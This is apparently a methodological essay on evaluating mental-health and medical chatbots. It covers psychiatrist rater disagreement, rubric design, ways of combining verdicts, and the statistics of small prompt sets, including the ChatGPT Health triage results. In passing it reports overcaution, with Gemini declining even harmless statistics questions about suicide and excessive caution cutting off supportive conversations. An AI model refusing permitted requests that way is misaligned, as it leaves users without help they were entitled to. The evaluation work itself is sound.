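The psychiatrists who disagreed about suicide and self-harm took part in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, by Kiana Jafari and colleagues. The team wrote 90 messages covering ten risks, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with delusions and punishing behaviour typical of ADHD. For each risk, they varied how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90. After a 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists independently scored the 360 responses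 from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote each one.

Single-rater reliability, ICC(2,1), ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening. For empathy it was 0.204, compared with 0.552 in the kidney disease study. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised reliability to 0.556 at best.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held coherent but incompatible views of good care. Their published figures are detailed enough to check much of this conclusion, and they give it mixed support.

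### Diagnosing the disagreement

The first step is to compare the raters' average scores on each item. In the table, disagreement means the average distance between a rater's score and the panel's mean for the same response. The second-to-last column shows what the disagreement would have been if each psychiatrist had given every response the same score, equal to that psychiatrist's average.

| Factor | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | From averages alone | Actual |
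|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Severity of potential harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

Most of the disagreement about boundaries comes from Rater C's much lower scores. This steady gap suggests that Rater C understands the item differently. On active listening, the averages are close and the psychiatrists mostly disagreed about particular responses. Slips, missing context or personal reactions could explain those disagreements, but we can't tell which from the averages.

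Averages can also reveal that someone has read a scale backwards. The rubric gives a severity score of 5 to a response with no foreseeable harm, so Rater C's average of 4.73 should mean that C found the responses the safest. Jafari and colleagues instead take it to mean that C saw the most harm, and present this as part of C's coherent outlook. Either C used the scale backwards or Jafari and colleagues misread it. If C followed the rubric, C found the responses harmless but inadequate, and Rater B saw the most danger.

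The next step is to cross-tabulate each pair of raters, counting how often each combination of scores occurs. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses (92%) a 2 for boundaries. Of the 170 responses that Rater A gave a 4, C gave 163 (96%) a 2. That is barely above C's overall rate, although Jafari and colleagues cite it as evidence of fundamentally different standards. The cross-tabulation mainly shows that C's boundaries scores hardly distinguished one response from another. This may also be why C's scores for empathy and boundaries were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Rater B's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.90, which suggests that B based both on one overall impression.

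The psychiatrists disagreed to some extent on every topic. Disagreement was highest for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602) or supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598), followed by self-harm (0.566) and delusions (0.564), and lowest for ADHD (0.461). It was also higher for high-severity messages (0.552) than for low-severity (0.512) or moderate ones (0.497). The gap between suicide and ADHD is 0.137 points, with a 95% interval of 0.024 to 0.256. It is probably real, but it is small compared with the 1.69-point gap between Raters A and C on boundaries.

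Disagreement about boundaries also differed by model. It was 0.92 for GPT-5's responses and 0.65 for Llama 3.2's, so a panel's level of agreement on one chatbot's responses may not carry over to another's.

Having the raters rescore some responses blind helps to separate mistakes from settled opinions. A rater who gives the same unusual score twice probably means it. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rescoring data. Carelessness probably doesn't explain 332 identical scores, but it could explain some of the scattered disagreement about active listening.

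Finally, the team can ask raters to explain particular scores. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), a study of how people judge whether one sentence follows from another, four annotators gave reasons for their labels. They then judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense, without being told who wrote it. A clinical panel could do the same. A rater who rejects their own earlier reason probably made a mistake in the original score. When colleagues scored the response differently but accept the rater's reason, that suggests the disagreement is defensible.

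Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three orientations:

- **Safety first (Rater A).** A asked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed those that did no active harm, even if they offered little help.
- **Therapeutic engagement (Rater B).** B asked whether the person would go on to seek help. A safe but cold response could fail because the person might close the chat and not try again.
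- **Cultural context (Rater C).** C asked whether a response would suit people from different communities, and wanted the chatbot to be explicit about its limits.

These accounts are plausible, but only one psychiatrist represents each orientation, so nobody can separate the orientation's effect from that person's other habits. The interviews also came after the ratings, when people may give tidier reasons than the ones they acted on.

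Some of the psychiatrists' explanations for disagreeing involved missing context. Rater B had to imagine who was receiving each response, and said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) provides larger-scale evidence that missing context matters. It covers 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether chatbot responses met specific criteria. In a subset where other physicians had classified the prompts, raters disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the prompt was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Filling in missing facts should therefore help, although these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

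The boundaries item also had an unclear rubric. It describes a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as stating the chatbot's role clearly and recommending professional care when warranted. A response that recommends a doctor, doesn't overstep and has no disclaimer fits half of each description. Rater C gave high scores only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while Rater A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values, but the unclear rubric may explain the disagreement.

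Three yes-or-no items would avoid the problem: whether the response says it comes from an AI, whether it diagnoses or prescribes, and whether it recommends professional help. The psychiatrists could probably agree on all three and still disagree about whether a disclaimer matters, but that disagreement would then be visible in their choice of scoring rule.

### Clinicians who mostly agreed

Bentley and colleagues got very different results in their validation study for the suicide-risk benchmark VERA-MH. They simulated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns, in which language models played users talking to GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3. One psychologist and two counsellors or family therapists, from a pool of six clinicians, rated each conversation.

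The clinicians filled in a 30-item form that led to a rating on each of five dimensions: detecting risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care, holding a supportive conversation and keeping to the limits of AI. The possible ratings were "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant".

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.82. All three clinicians agreed on 336 of the 450 ratings, split two to one on 113, and gave three different answers on one. The most common mismatch was between the two extremes, "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which accounted for 63 of the 229 mismatched pairs of ratings. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a different answer to a single item can move a rating from one extreme to the other.

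The team also gave the conversations and the same form to four language models. GPT-4o's ratings had an alpha of 0.81 (0.75 to 0.87) with the clinicians' majority view, and the other three models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. Comparing against a majority view raises alpha, as it did for the German physicians, so GPT-4o's figure doesn't show that it agreed with the clinicians better than they agreed with one another. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, gives the same warning about comparing a model with two experts' average. Adding GPT-4o to the panel as an extra rater is a fairer comparison, and it gives an alpha of 0.76, almost the same as the clinicians' own.

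The models also gave a different rating 15% to 23% of the time when the clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm".

### Explaining the gap

Alpha pooled across all items was 0.15 for the three psychiatrists and 0.77 for the VERA-MH clinicians. Both studies report alpha, so the choice of statistic can't explain the difference. Jafari and colleagues' pooled ICC, 0.27, is higher than their alpha but still far below 0.77. Bentley and colleagues also recalculated alpha to account for the size of disagreements, and the result barely changed.

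If the responses the psychiatrists rated varied less in quality than VERA-MH's, that could have lowered the psychiatrists' alpha, but it would normally have raised their raw agreement. Pairs of psychiatrists gave identical scores only 31% to 38% of the time, while pairs of VERA-MH clinicians did so 83% of the time. Having five options instead of four explains at most a little of this gap. A difference in spread may still contribute to it, because raters tend to agree about very good and very bad responses and VERA-MH may have had more of those, though nobody has checked.

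Three other explanations are plausible but untested, because the studies differed in all of these ways at once:

- **A more concrete rubric.** The VERA-MH form asked about specific behaviours, whereas the psychiatrists matched each response to a general description. Borgohain and Mariathas's results fit this explanation. With specific yes-or-no criteria, differences in physicians' overall leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in their verdicts. But nobody has given the same clinicians both kinds of rubric.
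- **More similar raters.** The VERA-MH clinicians shared an employer and got feedback as they went, whereas Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties and orientations. Bentley and colleagues accept that the shared employer may have inflated agreement.
- **Whole conversations.** Twenty turns reveal more about a user than one message does, which should reduce guesswork. They also give raters more to overlook. In practice ratings, the VERA-MH clinicians agreed less about chatbots with longer, more complicated responses.

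A third study suggests that specific questions can produce high agreement even among people without clinical training. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, Reese, Zeneli and colleagues (2026) adapted 16 messages from published descriptions of patients with psychosis. Four models answered each message, and two raters judged the 64 responses on seven yes-or-no criteria developed with psychologists and psychiatrists. Cohen's kappa was 0.80. The raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training or professional experience of psychosis, so their agreement can't show that clinicians would reach the same verdicts.

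The raters then settled their disagreements together, and the team compared three language models' ratings with this human consensus. Kappa was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three models scored 0.74. The vote matched the consensus almost perfectly on whether a response failed to suggest professional help (0.97), but poorly on whether it encouraged or embellished a delusion (0.34).

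The criteria also settle some clinical questions in advance. Under them, asking more about the user's beliefs or offering actionable advice is a fault, whereas Jafari and colleagues' rubric gives higher marks for clarifying questions and a tailored, step-by-step plan. The same response could therefore do well in one study and badly in the other, even if the raters in each agreed perfectly, because the disagreement would be between the experts who wrote the rubrics.

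### Whether more raters or better rubrics would help

In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), Jafari argues that averaging can't reach the truth when experts disagree, whether there are "3, 10, or 1,000" of them. According to the article, the team also polled over 100 psychiatrists at a conference and found them almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness. This suggests the disagreement isn't peculiar to three people. But the poll was informal, and the article doesn't include figures or specify what rubric, if any, the audience used.

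More raters would make the average more stable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 10 psychiatrists for active listening, 16 for empathy and 42 for boundaries. Jafari is right that a stable average isn't necessarily correct, and if opinion is divided, the average may match nobody's view. But a larger panel would also show how common each view is, which anyone choosing a standard for a product would want to know. Three psychiatrists are too few to tell whether a third of the profession shares Rater C's standard for disclaimers or only one in fifty.

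The case against better rubrics is weaker, because Jafari and colleagues tried only one rubric and one calibration session. They argue that longer discussion might produce conformity, and that adjudication would require someone to abandon their clinical philosophy. These are reasonable objections to persuading raters to agree, but they don't apply to splitting an item that combines two questions. In the delusions study described earlier, agreement was much better after the researchers split such an item and recoded the replies.

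Still, even a perfectly clear rubric can't show that its standard is right. The psychiatrists' results are good evidence that expert agreement can't be taken for granted, and Jafari and colleagues make a similar point when they call the results an existence proof. But the results are not evidence that the psychiatrists would disagree whatever rubric they used.

### Turning different ratings into one verdict

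Some disagreement will remain after the team has corrected slips and rewritten unclear items, and someone has to decide what to do with it. For example, two clinicians might rate a response to a suicidal user as best practice while a third sees a high potential for harm.

| Rule | Result | What the verdict means |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Between suboptimal and best practice | The response is middling, which no rater thought |
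| Majority vote | Best practice | Most of the panel approved, and the warning disappears |
| Adjudication | Depends on the discussion | The panel reached a joint view, perhaps that of its most persuasive member |
| Most cautious rater | High potential for harm | At least one rater saw serious danger |
| Full distribution | Two best practice, one high potential for harm | The panel disagreed, and the reader can see how |

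Averaging is the hardest to defend for a safety verdict. If Raters A and B give a response a 4 for boundaries and Rater C gives it a 2, the average is about 3. In the rubric, a 3 means a partial disclaimer and a mildly over-directive response, but perhaps none of the raters saw that in the response.

Majority voting and the most-cautious rule make different kinds of mistake. Take 100 responses, 10 of them truly unsafe. Suppose each rater independently catches 70% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones:

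| Rule | Unsafe responses caught, of 10 | Safe responses flagged, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Majority of three | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| Any one of three | 9.7 | 24.4 |

Majority voting mostly removes false alarms, while the most-cautious rule mostly removes misses. The cautious rule therefore suits screening before release, when a false alarm only means that an expert has to take another look. It works less well as a final verdict because it gets stricter with every rater added. With ten such raters, the rule would flag about 65% of the safe responses.

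The calculation also assumes that each response is either safe or unsafe and that raters sometimes get it wrong. If raters instead have different standards, the cautious rule amounts to using the strictest one. If a score of 2 counted as a failure, Rater C alone would fail at least 92% of the responses on boundaries. Excessive caution can also harm users. Jafari and colleagues point out that cutting off a supportive conversation to send users elsewhere may hurt those with little access to professional care.

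In the VERA-MH study, the clinicians' majority view was "high potential for harm" for 106 of the 450 ratings (24%). Based on the published counts, using the most cautious clinician's rating each time would have raised this to between 28% and 34%. Using the psychologist's rating would have changed it much less, because the psychologist disagreed with the other two clinicians in only 7 of the 113 two-to-one splits.

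Adjudication suits slips, such as an overlooked crisis number, better than differences of standards, where seniority may decide the outcome.

Reporting the full distribution of ratings loses the least information, but a developer still needs a rule for turning those ratings into a decision about whether to release the chatbot. The team can choose the rule before rating starts, publish the individual scores and show how the decision would change under another rule. For a set of 30 responses, a paper might report that a majority of raters flagged two as harmful and at least one rater flagged six, and then print all six with the raters' reasons.

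## What a small set of prompts can support

Testing a chatbot on 30 messages shows only how it answered those 30, even if the team picks good raters, writes a clear rubric and agrees on how to combine verdicts. Users will write different messages, and whether the results apply to those depends on where the 30 came from as well as how many there are.

### What the prompts stand for

The same pass rate means different things depending on how a team chose its prompts. Some teams take messages from existing collections, some work from a list of topics, and some write hard cases meant to make a chatbot fail.

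Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, in *Between Help and Harm*, started with about 239,000 messages from 12 public mental health datasets and picked 2,046 to test five models. They chose messages to cover six kinds of crisis, so any overall failure rate depends partly on how many of each kind they picked. Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, found 238 questions about emergency care on websites and cut them down to 15. They acknowledge that what patients often ask about differs from what emergency departments treat, especially when people would call an ambulance instead of looking for advice. Jafari and colleagues' 90 messages each targeted a known risk, such as colluding with a delusion. A high failure rate on such messages is a reason to fix the chatbot, but it isn't an estimate of how often ordinary users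 get a bad response.

Few teams draw their prompts at random. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) did, in measuring how often models abandon a correct medical answer, or fail to give one, because the user asserts something false. It randomly sampled 500 questions from MedQuAD, a public collection, in proportion to the collection's sources and question types, so its results apply to MedQuAD as a whole. The five models gave in 4.65% of the time overall, but the rate was 16.6% for questions about epidemiology and risk factors and 1.8% for general descriptions of a disease and its outlook. Two teams that each wrote 30 sensible medical questions could therefore have reported rates nine times apart for the same models, depending on the types of question they chose.

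Herbert Clark described the underlying mistake in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Suppose psychologists show 20 nouns and 20 verbs to a group of volunteers, find that the volunteers recognise the nouns faster, and conclude that people recognise nouns faster than verbs. The usual statistics accounted for how the results might differ with other volunteers, but not with other words. Clark argued that researchers who want to generalise beyond the words they tested have to treat those words as a sample too.

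If a chatbot responds appropriately to 27 of 30 prompts, that result describes those 30 prompts, however they were chosen. Saying that the chatbot responds appropriately about 90% of the time extends the result to other prompts like them, so readers need to know which prompts count as similar. A confidence interval doesn't define that larger group. The standard formulas assume that someone drew the prompts independently and at random from a larger collection. If a psychologist made up the 30 messages in an afternoon, the only such collection is the messages this psychologist tends to think of. The interval is still worth reporting as a minimum, because it shows how uncertain the result would be if the sampling had been perfect.

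The mix of prompts affects the failure rate even when each prompt is realistic. In the invented study of 30 prompts, suppose all three inappropriate responses came from the four prompts that mentioned suicide. The failure rate is 10% for the whole set and 75% for the suicide prompts. If 2% of real messages mention suicide and the chatbot handles everything else perfectly, the rate among real users is 1.5%. This last figure is the least reliable, since 26 clean responses are far too few to show that the chatbot handles everything else perfectly. A team that deliberately includes extra high-risk prompts, which is usually sensible, should report the results for those prompts separately before combining them with the rest.

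### Twenty-seven appropriate responses out of 30

The textbook interval for a proportion p from n prompts is p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n). For 27 passes out of 30, it runs from 79% to 101%, but a proportion can't exceed 100%. The formula also gives an interval of zero width when every response passes, even though 30 passes out of 30 don't show that the model will always pass.

Wilson's interval, which dates from 1927, avoids both problems. It includes every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, and it calculates the expected scatter separately for each of those rates instead of using the observed proportion throughout. With z = 1.96:

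centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

half-width = z × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

If 27 of 30 responses pass, the interval is centred on 85.5% with a half-width of 11.1 percentage points, so it runs from about 74% to 97%. The chatbot could be failing as few as one message in thirty or as many as one in four.

Error bars are a fairly recent habit in AI evaluation. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) urged researchers to treat test questions as draws from a larger unseen population and to report standard errors. Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova showed that confidence intervals based on the theorem are too narrow for small samples, and recommended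 Bayesian intervals or, for simple pass rates, Wilson intervals. Nearly every clinician-rated study in this field is small enough for their warning to apply.

### No unsafe responses out of 30

The psychologist in the invented study marked no response as unsafe. If the true unsafe rate is u, the chance that 30 independent prompts all get safe responses is (1 − u)³⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving for u gives the highest rate that the data can't exclude at the one-sided 95% level:

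u = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

The bound is approximately 3 ÷ n, which gives 10% here. A single verdict can change it a lot, and it would have been 14.9% if the psychologist had marked one response unsafe.

A small set of prompts can produce no unsafe responses even if the model's true unsafe rate is nearly one in ten. Medical Economics cites an estimate that 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations with ChatGPT. If each of them got one response that mattered, an unsafe rate of 9.5% would mean about 53,000 unsafe responses a week, and a rate of 1% would mean 5,600.

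Missed hazards raise the upper limit on the rate of unsafe responses. If the rater catches only 70% of unsafe responses, the 9.5% limit applies only to those the rater notices, and the limit for all unsafe responses is 9.5% ÷ 0.7, or about 13.6%. The table shows how many responses, all marked safe, a team would need to rule out a given rate.

| Unsafe rate to exclude | Rater catches everything | Rater catches 70% |
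|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 42 |
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 |

The last column assumes that the rater's misses are random. A rater who never recognises one kind of danger, such as advice to stop a medication suddenly, will keep passing responses that contain it, however many prompts the team adds.

A single clinician could rate 299 responses in a few weeks, but 2,995 is more than most panels could rate. Claims that a chatbot almost never does something dangerous therefore need other evidence, such as automated screening or prompts that focus on the situations where the danger arises. If a team can show that nearly all of the risk comes from one kind of message, 299 safe responses to such messages are much stronger evidence than 299 spread across everything users write.

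### Prompts that resemble one another

All these calculations treat the prompts as independent, but prompt sets often contain several versions of the same question. Ping and colleagues wrote 48 versions of each question, varying who the user claimed to be, what evidence they offered, when they objected and whether the model was given the correct answer. A team that did this with only 10 medical questions would have 480 items, but a model that knows nothing about the disease in one question may well fail all 48 versions of it.

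The intra-cluster correlation measures how alike the results within a family are. It is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between families, here between the 10 questions. For families of m items each:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intra-cluster correlation

effective number of items = total items ÷ design effect

With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 47 × 0.1 = 5.7, so the 480 items carry about as much information as 84 independent ones. If none of the 480 responses were unsafe, the upper bound on the unsafe rate would be roughly 3.5%, not the 0.6% calculated from all 480. Writing more versions of the 10 prompts hardly helps, because the effective number of items can never exceed 10 ÷ 0.1, or 100. With a correlation of 0.5, the 480 items are equivalent to about 20 independent ones.

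Responses to the same question can be highly correlated. Ping and colleagues estimated how much the odds of a model giving in to the user varied between questions and between models. When the user objected after the model's first answer, the odds were about 16 times the usual for a question one standard deviation above average, and 5.6 times for a model one standard deviation above average. When the false claim came in the opening message, the odds were 67 times the usual for such a question and 3.2 times for such a model. They ran 1.2 million trials, but the relevant sample size for a claim about medical questions in general is the 500 questions they used.

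Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, show how much an interval can widen when it accounts for related responses. They gave 15 chatbots 112 written cases at four levels of urgency and asked how soon the person needed care. Of the 415 usable responses to emergencies, 23 (5.5%) recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. Wilson's formula gives an interval of 3.7% to 8.2%. But the 415 responses come from only 28 emergencies, each read by up to 15 chatbots, and if one chatbot misjudges a case, another is more likely to misjudge it too. Weilnhammer and colleagues' interval, which accounts for grouping by case and by chatbot, is 1.8% to 15.9%, about three times as wide. Miller found a similar ratio on some popular AI tests.

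Researchers can account for prompt families by calculating cluster-robust standard errors, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did, or by resampling whole families in a bootstrap. With only a handful of families, both methods become unreliable and tend to give confidence intervals that are too narrow. A team with six underlying scenarios is better off listing the results for each.

### Asking the same question a hundred times

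Prompts repeated word for word form the most closely related family. *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain and colleagues, 2025) used this approach with 30 questions about suicide. Thirteen psychiatrists and clinical psychologists rated how risky a direct answer to each question would be, and the team averaged the ratings to sort the questions into five levels, from very low to very high risk. According to 404 Media, the team put each question 100 times to each of GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in October 2024. PsyPost reports that two team members then coded all 9,000 responses as direct or not.

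The chatbots behaved sensibly at the extremes of risk. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that ChatGPT and Claude answered every very-low-risk question directly and that all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. Between those extremes, their answers had little relation to the clinicians' ratings. Psychiatric News (2025) reported that ChatGPT gave direct answers to 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones. Gemini avoided most questions, including harmless ones about statistics.

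The 100 repeats make the results for individual questions very reliable. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that ChatGPT had answered a particular high-risk question 100% of the time. A single answer could have been a fluke, but 100 out of 100 means the true rate for that question, model and date is very likely at least 97%. Likewise, if a chatbot refuses a question 100 times out of 100, its true rate of direct answers to that question is very likely below 3%. Repeats also reveal rare behaviour. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a question one time in 20, the chance of seeing it is 5% with one try, 23% with five and over 99% with 100.

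But there are still only 30 questions. Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide* reports that, on high-risk questions, ChatGPT's 78% and Claude's 69% each came from direct answers to four questions, and Gemini's 20% came from one. Swapping a single question could easily have reversed the five-point gap between ChatGPT's high-risk and low-risk rates. If differences between questions account for 80% of the variance in whether a chatbot answers directly, 3,000 responses to 30 questions provide about as much information on suicide questions in general as 37 responses to 37 different questions.

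A pooled percentage can also hide which kind of problem a chatbot has. A rate of 20% could mean that it answers the same fifth of the questions every time, which a developer can fix by looking at those questions, or that it answers every question one time in five, which is harder to fix. Papers that repeat each question should therefore report the rate for each one.

How much repeats reveal depends on the task. When Weilnhammer and colleagues sent the same messages three times, the chatbots chose nearly the same urgency level each time (ICC 0.971), but they had only four labels to choose from and ran at a low-randomness setting. Xiao and colleagues, who collected ordinary prose replies from public apps, saw two or three of 20 verdicts change within three days. A team can run a small pilot with a few repeats to see how much its own results vary. It can then divide its budget between repeats,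 new prompts and raters based on what each costs and how much variation each contributes.

### Rewording the prompt and updating the model

Repeating a prompt shows how a chatbot's responses vary for that wording. But users with the same problem word it differently, and a chatbot can consistently give one answer to one wording and the opposite answer to another.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found an extreme case of answer format changing a model's advice. They described an asthma attack to several models 25 times in each of two formats, asking for either a letter from A to D or an answer in prose. Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care when it had to choose a letter, but did so all 25 times in prose. GPT-5.2 recommended it 4 times by letter and 25 times in prose, while two Claude models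 recommended it every time in both formats. Repeating the test in only one format would not have revealed these differences.

Other changes of wording make little difference. Weilnhammer and colleagues had one language model write the users' messages, then had another write new ones from the same case notes. Average accuracy changed by 0.8 percentage points (95% interval −0.6 to 2.1). This is reassuring about the average, but verdicts on individual cases may have changed in both directions and cancelled out. Both sets also consisted of long, complete, AI-written messages of a kind few people in a crisis write, with a median of 564 words in the original set.

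The effect of wording can depend on the prompt set. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' first experiment, with 17 scenarios, models were 6.4 points more accurate when they answered patient-style messages in prose than under exam conditions. In the second, with 60 cases from another team, they were 3.1 points less accurate. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the instructions to the models, so the choice of cases may not fully explain the reversal. But each result had a p-value of 0.02 or below, and an earlier version of the paper, which had only the first experiment, concluded that natural conversation rescues performance. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say this isn't true in general.

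Companies also replace their models, often without changing the product's name. Live Science put a few of McBain and colleagues' higher-risk questions to a newer version of Gemini, which answered some directly, though the version in the study had been the least likely of the three models to do so. Sometimes companies withdraw the old model. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran their main tests in March 2026 and tried to fill in some missing responses in August, but by then their provider no longer offered two of the models. A result from a small prompt set is best read as describing the model at the time of testing, and the paper should give the exact version, the date and the settings.

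### The ChatGPT Health triage test

The most widely reported small-set result of 2026 concerns ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions that OpenAI launched in January. In February, Ramaswamy and colleagues published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* in Nature Medicine. They used 60 written cases in 16 versions each, varying details such as the patient's race and gender. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately. The main finding was that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of emergencies.

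Fraile Navarro and colleagues traced that figure through the released data to 33 of 64 responses. The 64 responses come from just four cases, two describing worsening asthma and two describing diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Only one case in each pair includes test results. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, so the error rate was 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis. As far as the published breakdown shows, no emergency in the set had an error rate near the average of the two diagnoses.

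If the 64 responses were independent, the interval around 51.6% would be 40% to 63%. For a claim about emergencies in general, it is closer to the truth to treat the two diagnoses as the independent observations, and an ordinary interval would then run from 0% to 100%. The 51.6% also leaves out some successes. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health correctly sent patients with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection to the emergency room. These cases were excluded because only the four asthma and ketoacidosis cases had "emergency department now" as their sole correct answer.

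OpenAI's objection was about realism. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold", and Medical Economics reports the company's argument that users would normally answer follow-up questions. How single messages compare with conversations is a separate problem, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues did test part of the objection. They gave one version of each case to six other models, with either the original wording or a patient-style rewrite, and asked for either a letter or prose. For the same four emergencies, the under-triage rates were:

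| | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style rewrite | 20.8% | 50.0% |

Most of the prose answers counted as errors told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. Two language models, acting as judges, had to match this advice to a lettered option, and they chose "within 24–48 hours". A physician who reviewed two of these answers considered them appropriate and safe.

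This reply also has weaknesses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't get access to ChatGPT Health, so they showed that the measurement is fragile but not how the product would do under a better one. They ran only one of the 16 versions of each case, and on that version, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one emergency out of four. Their table rests on the same four cases as the original headline result, and they acknowledge that their main significance tests don't account for related cases. One apparent failure also persisted across nearly every format. The six models sent the asthma patient without test results to the emergency department in only 7 of 42 responses. This is a failure only if the patient needed emergency care, and the reviewing physician didn't agree that they did.

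Disagreement over the correct urgency level affects triage tests more widely. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, pairs of clinicians rating the same case chose the same level 63% of the time. When the team defined emergencies by clinicians' ratings instead of the level it had originally assigned, the under-triage rate rose from 5.5% to 8.1%. They also report that OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the ChatGPT Health benchmark, and that all the under-triaged cases lacked test results.

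The count of 33 out of 64 is correct. It was worth publishing because it shows that ChatGPT Health can repeatedly give less urgent advice for asthma than the doctors who wrote the cases thought right, but we can't infer from it that the product misses half of all emergencies.

### What small sets do well

One prompt is enough to show that a failure can happen, even if it wasn't chosen at random. In the ChatGPT Health study, according to Healthcare Brew, only four of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts triggered a banner with the number of a crisis line. If the banner is supposed to appear every time, the ten failures show that it doesn't, but 14 cases are too few to show whether the usual failure rate is closer to 50% or 85%.

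Small sets can also detect large differences between chatbots if they all answer the same prompts. In *Expert-rated accuracy and safety of patient-facing dental radiology responses*, ChatGPT got better safety ratings than Gemini and Copilot on all 20 questions. If two chatbots were equally good, one would win all 20 about twice in a million tries. The published interval implies that ChatGPT would win on at least 83% of similar questions. This shows that the raters consistently preferred ChatGPT's responses, but it doesn't show that those responses were safe.

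Moderate differences are much harder to detect. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports major safety errors in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 7 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. The difference between 8% and 22% would matter a great deal to a patient, but its p-value is 0.085. In a paired comparison of two chatbots, only the prompts that one passes and the other fails help show which is better. If chatbot A passes five prompts that B fails and B never does better, the two-sided p-value is 0.06, and with six it is 0.03. If both chatbots usually pass, a set of 30 prompts may not include six that only one of them passes.

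A small fixed set is also useful for regression checks, in which a developer reruns the same prompts after every update to see whether anything has got worse. Clark's objection doesn't apply here, because the developer wants to know about these particular prompts, perhaps because each one caused trouble in the past. If an earlier version told a user to stop a medication abruptly, the developer can send that user's message to the new version 100 times. If the advice never recurs, its rate on that message is probably below 3%.

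Regression checks need a baseline, since some verdicts change even when the model doesn't. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared newer and older chatbots from four families, and the share of emergencies they recognised changed by +7.1, −3.6, 0 and +4.2 percentage points. Each chatbot was tested on at most 28 emergencies, so the 3.6-point fall represents a single case. Running the old version several times first shows how many verdicts to expect to change by chance. Developers should also keep some prompts in reserve, because a team that adjusts its chatbot until it passes all 30 prompts learns very little about how it handles others.

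## Dividing a fixed budget between prompts, repeated responses and raters

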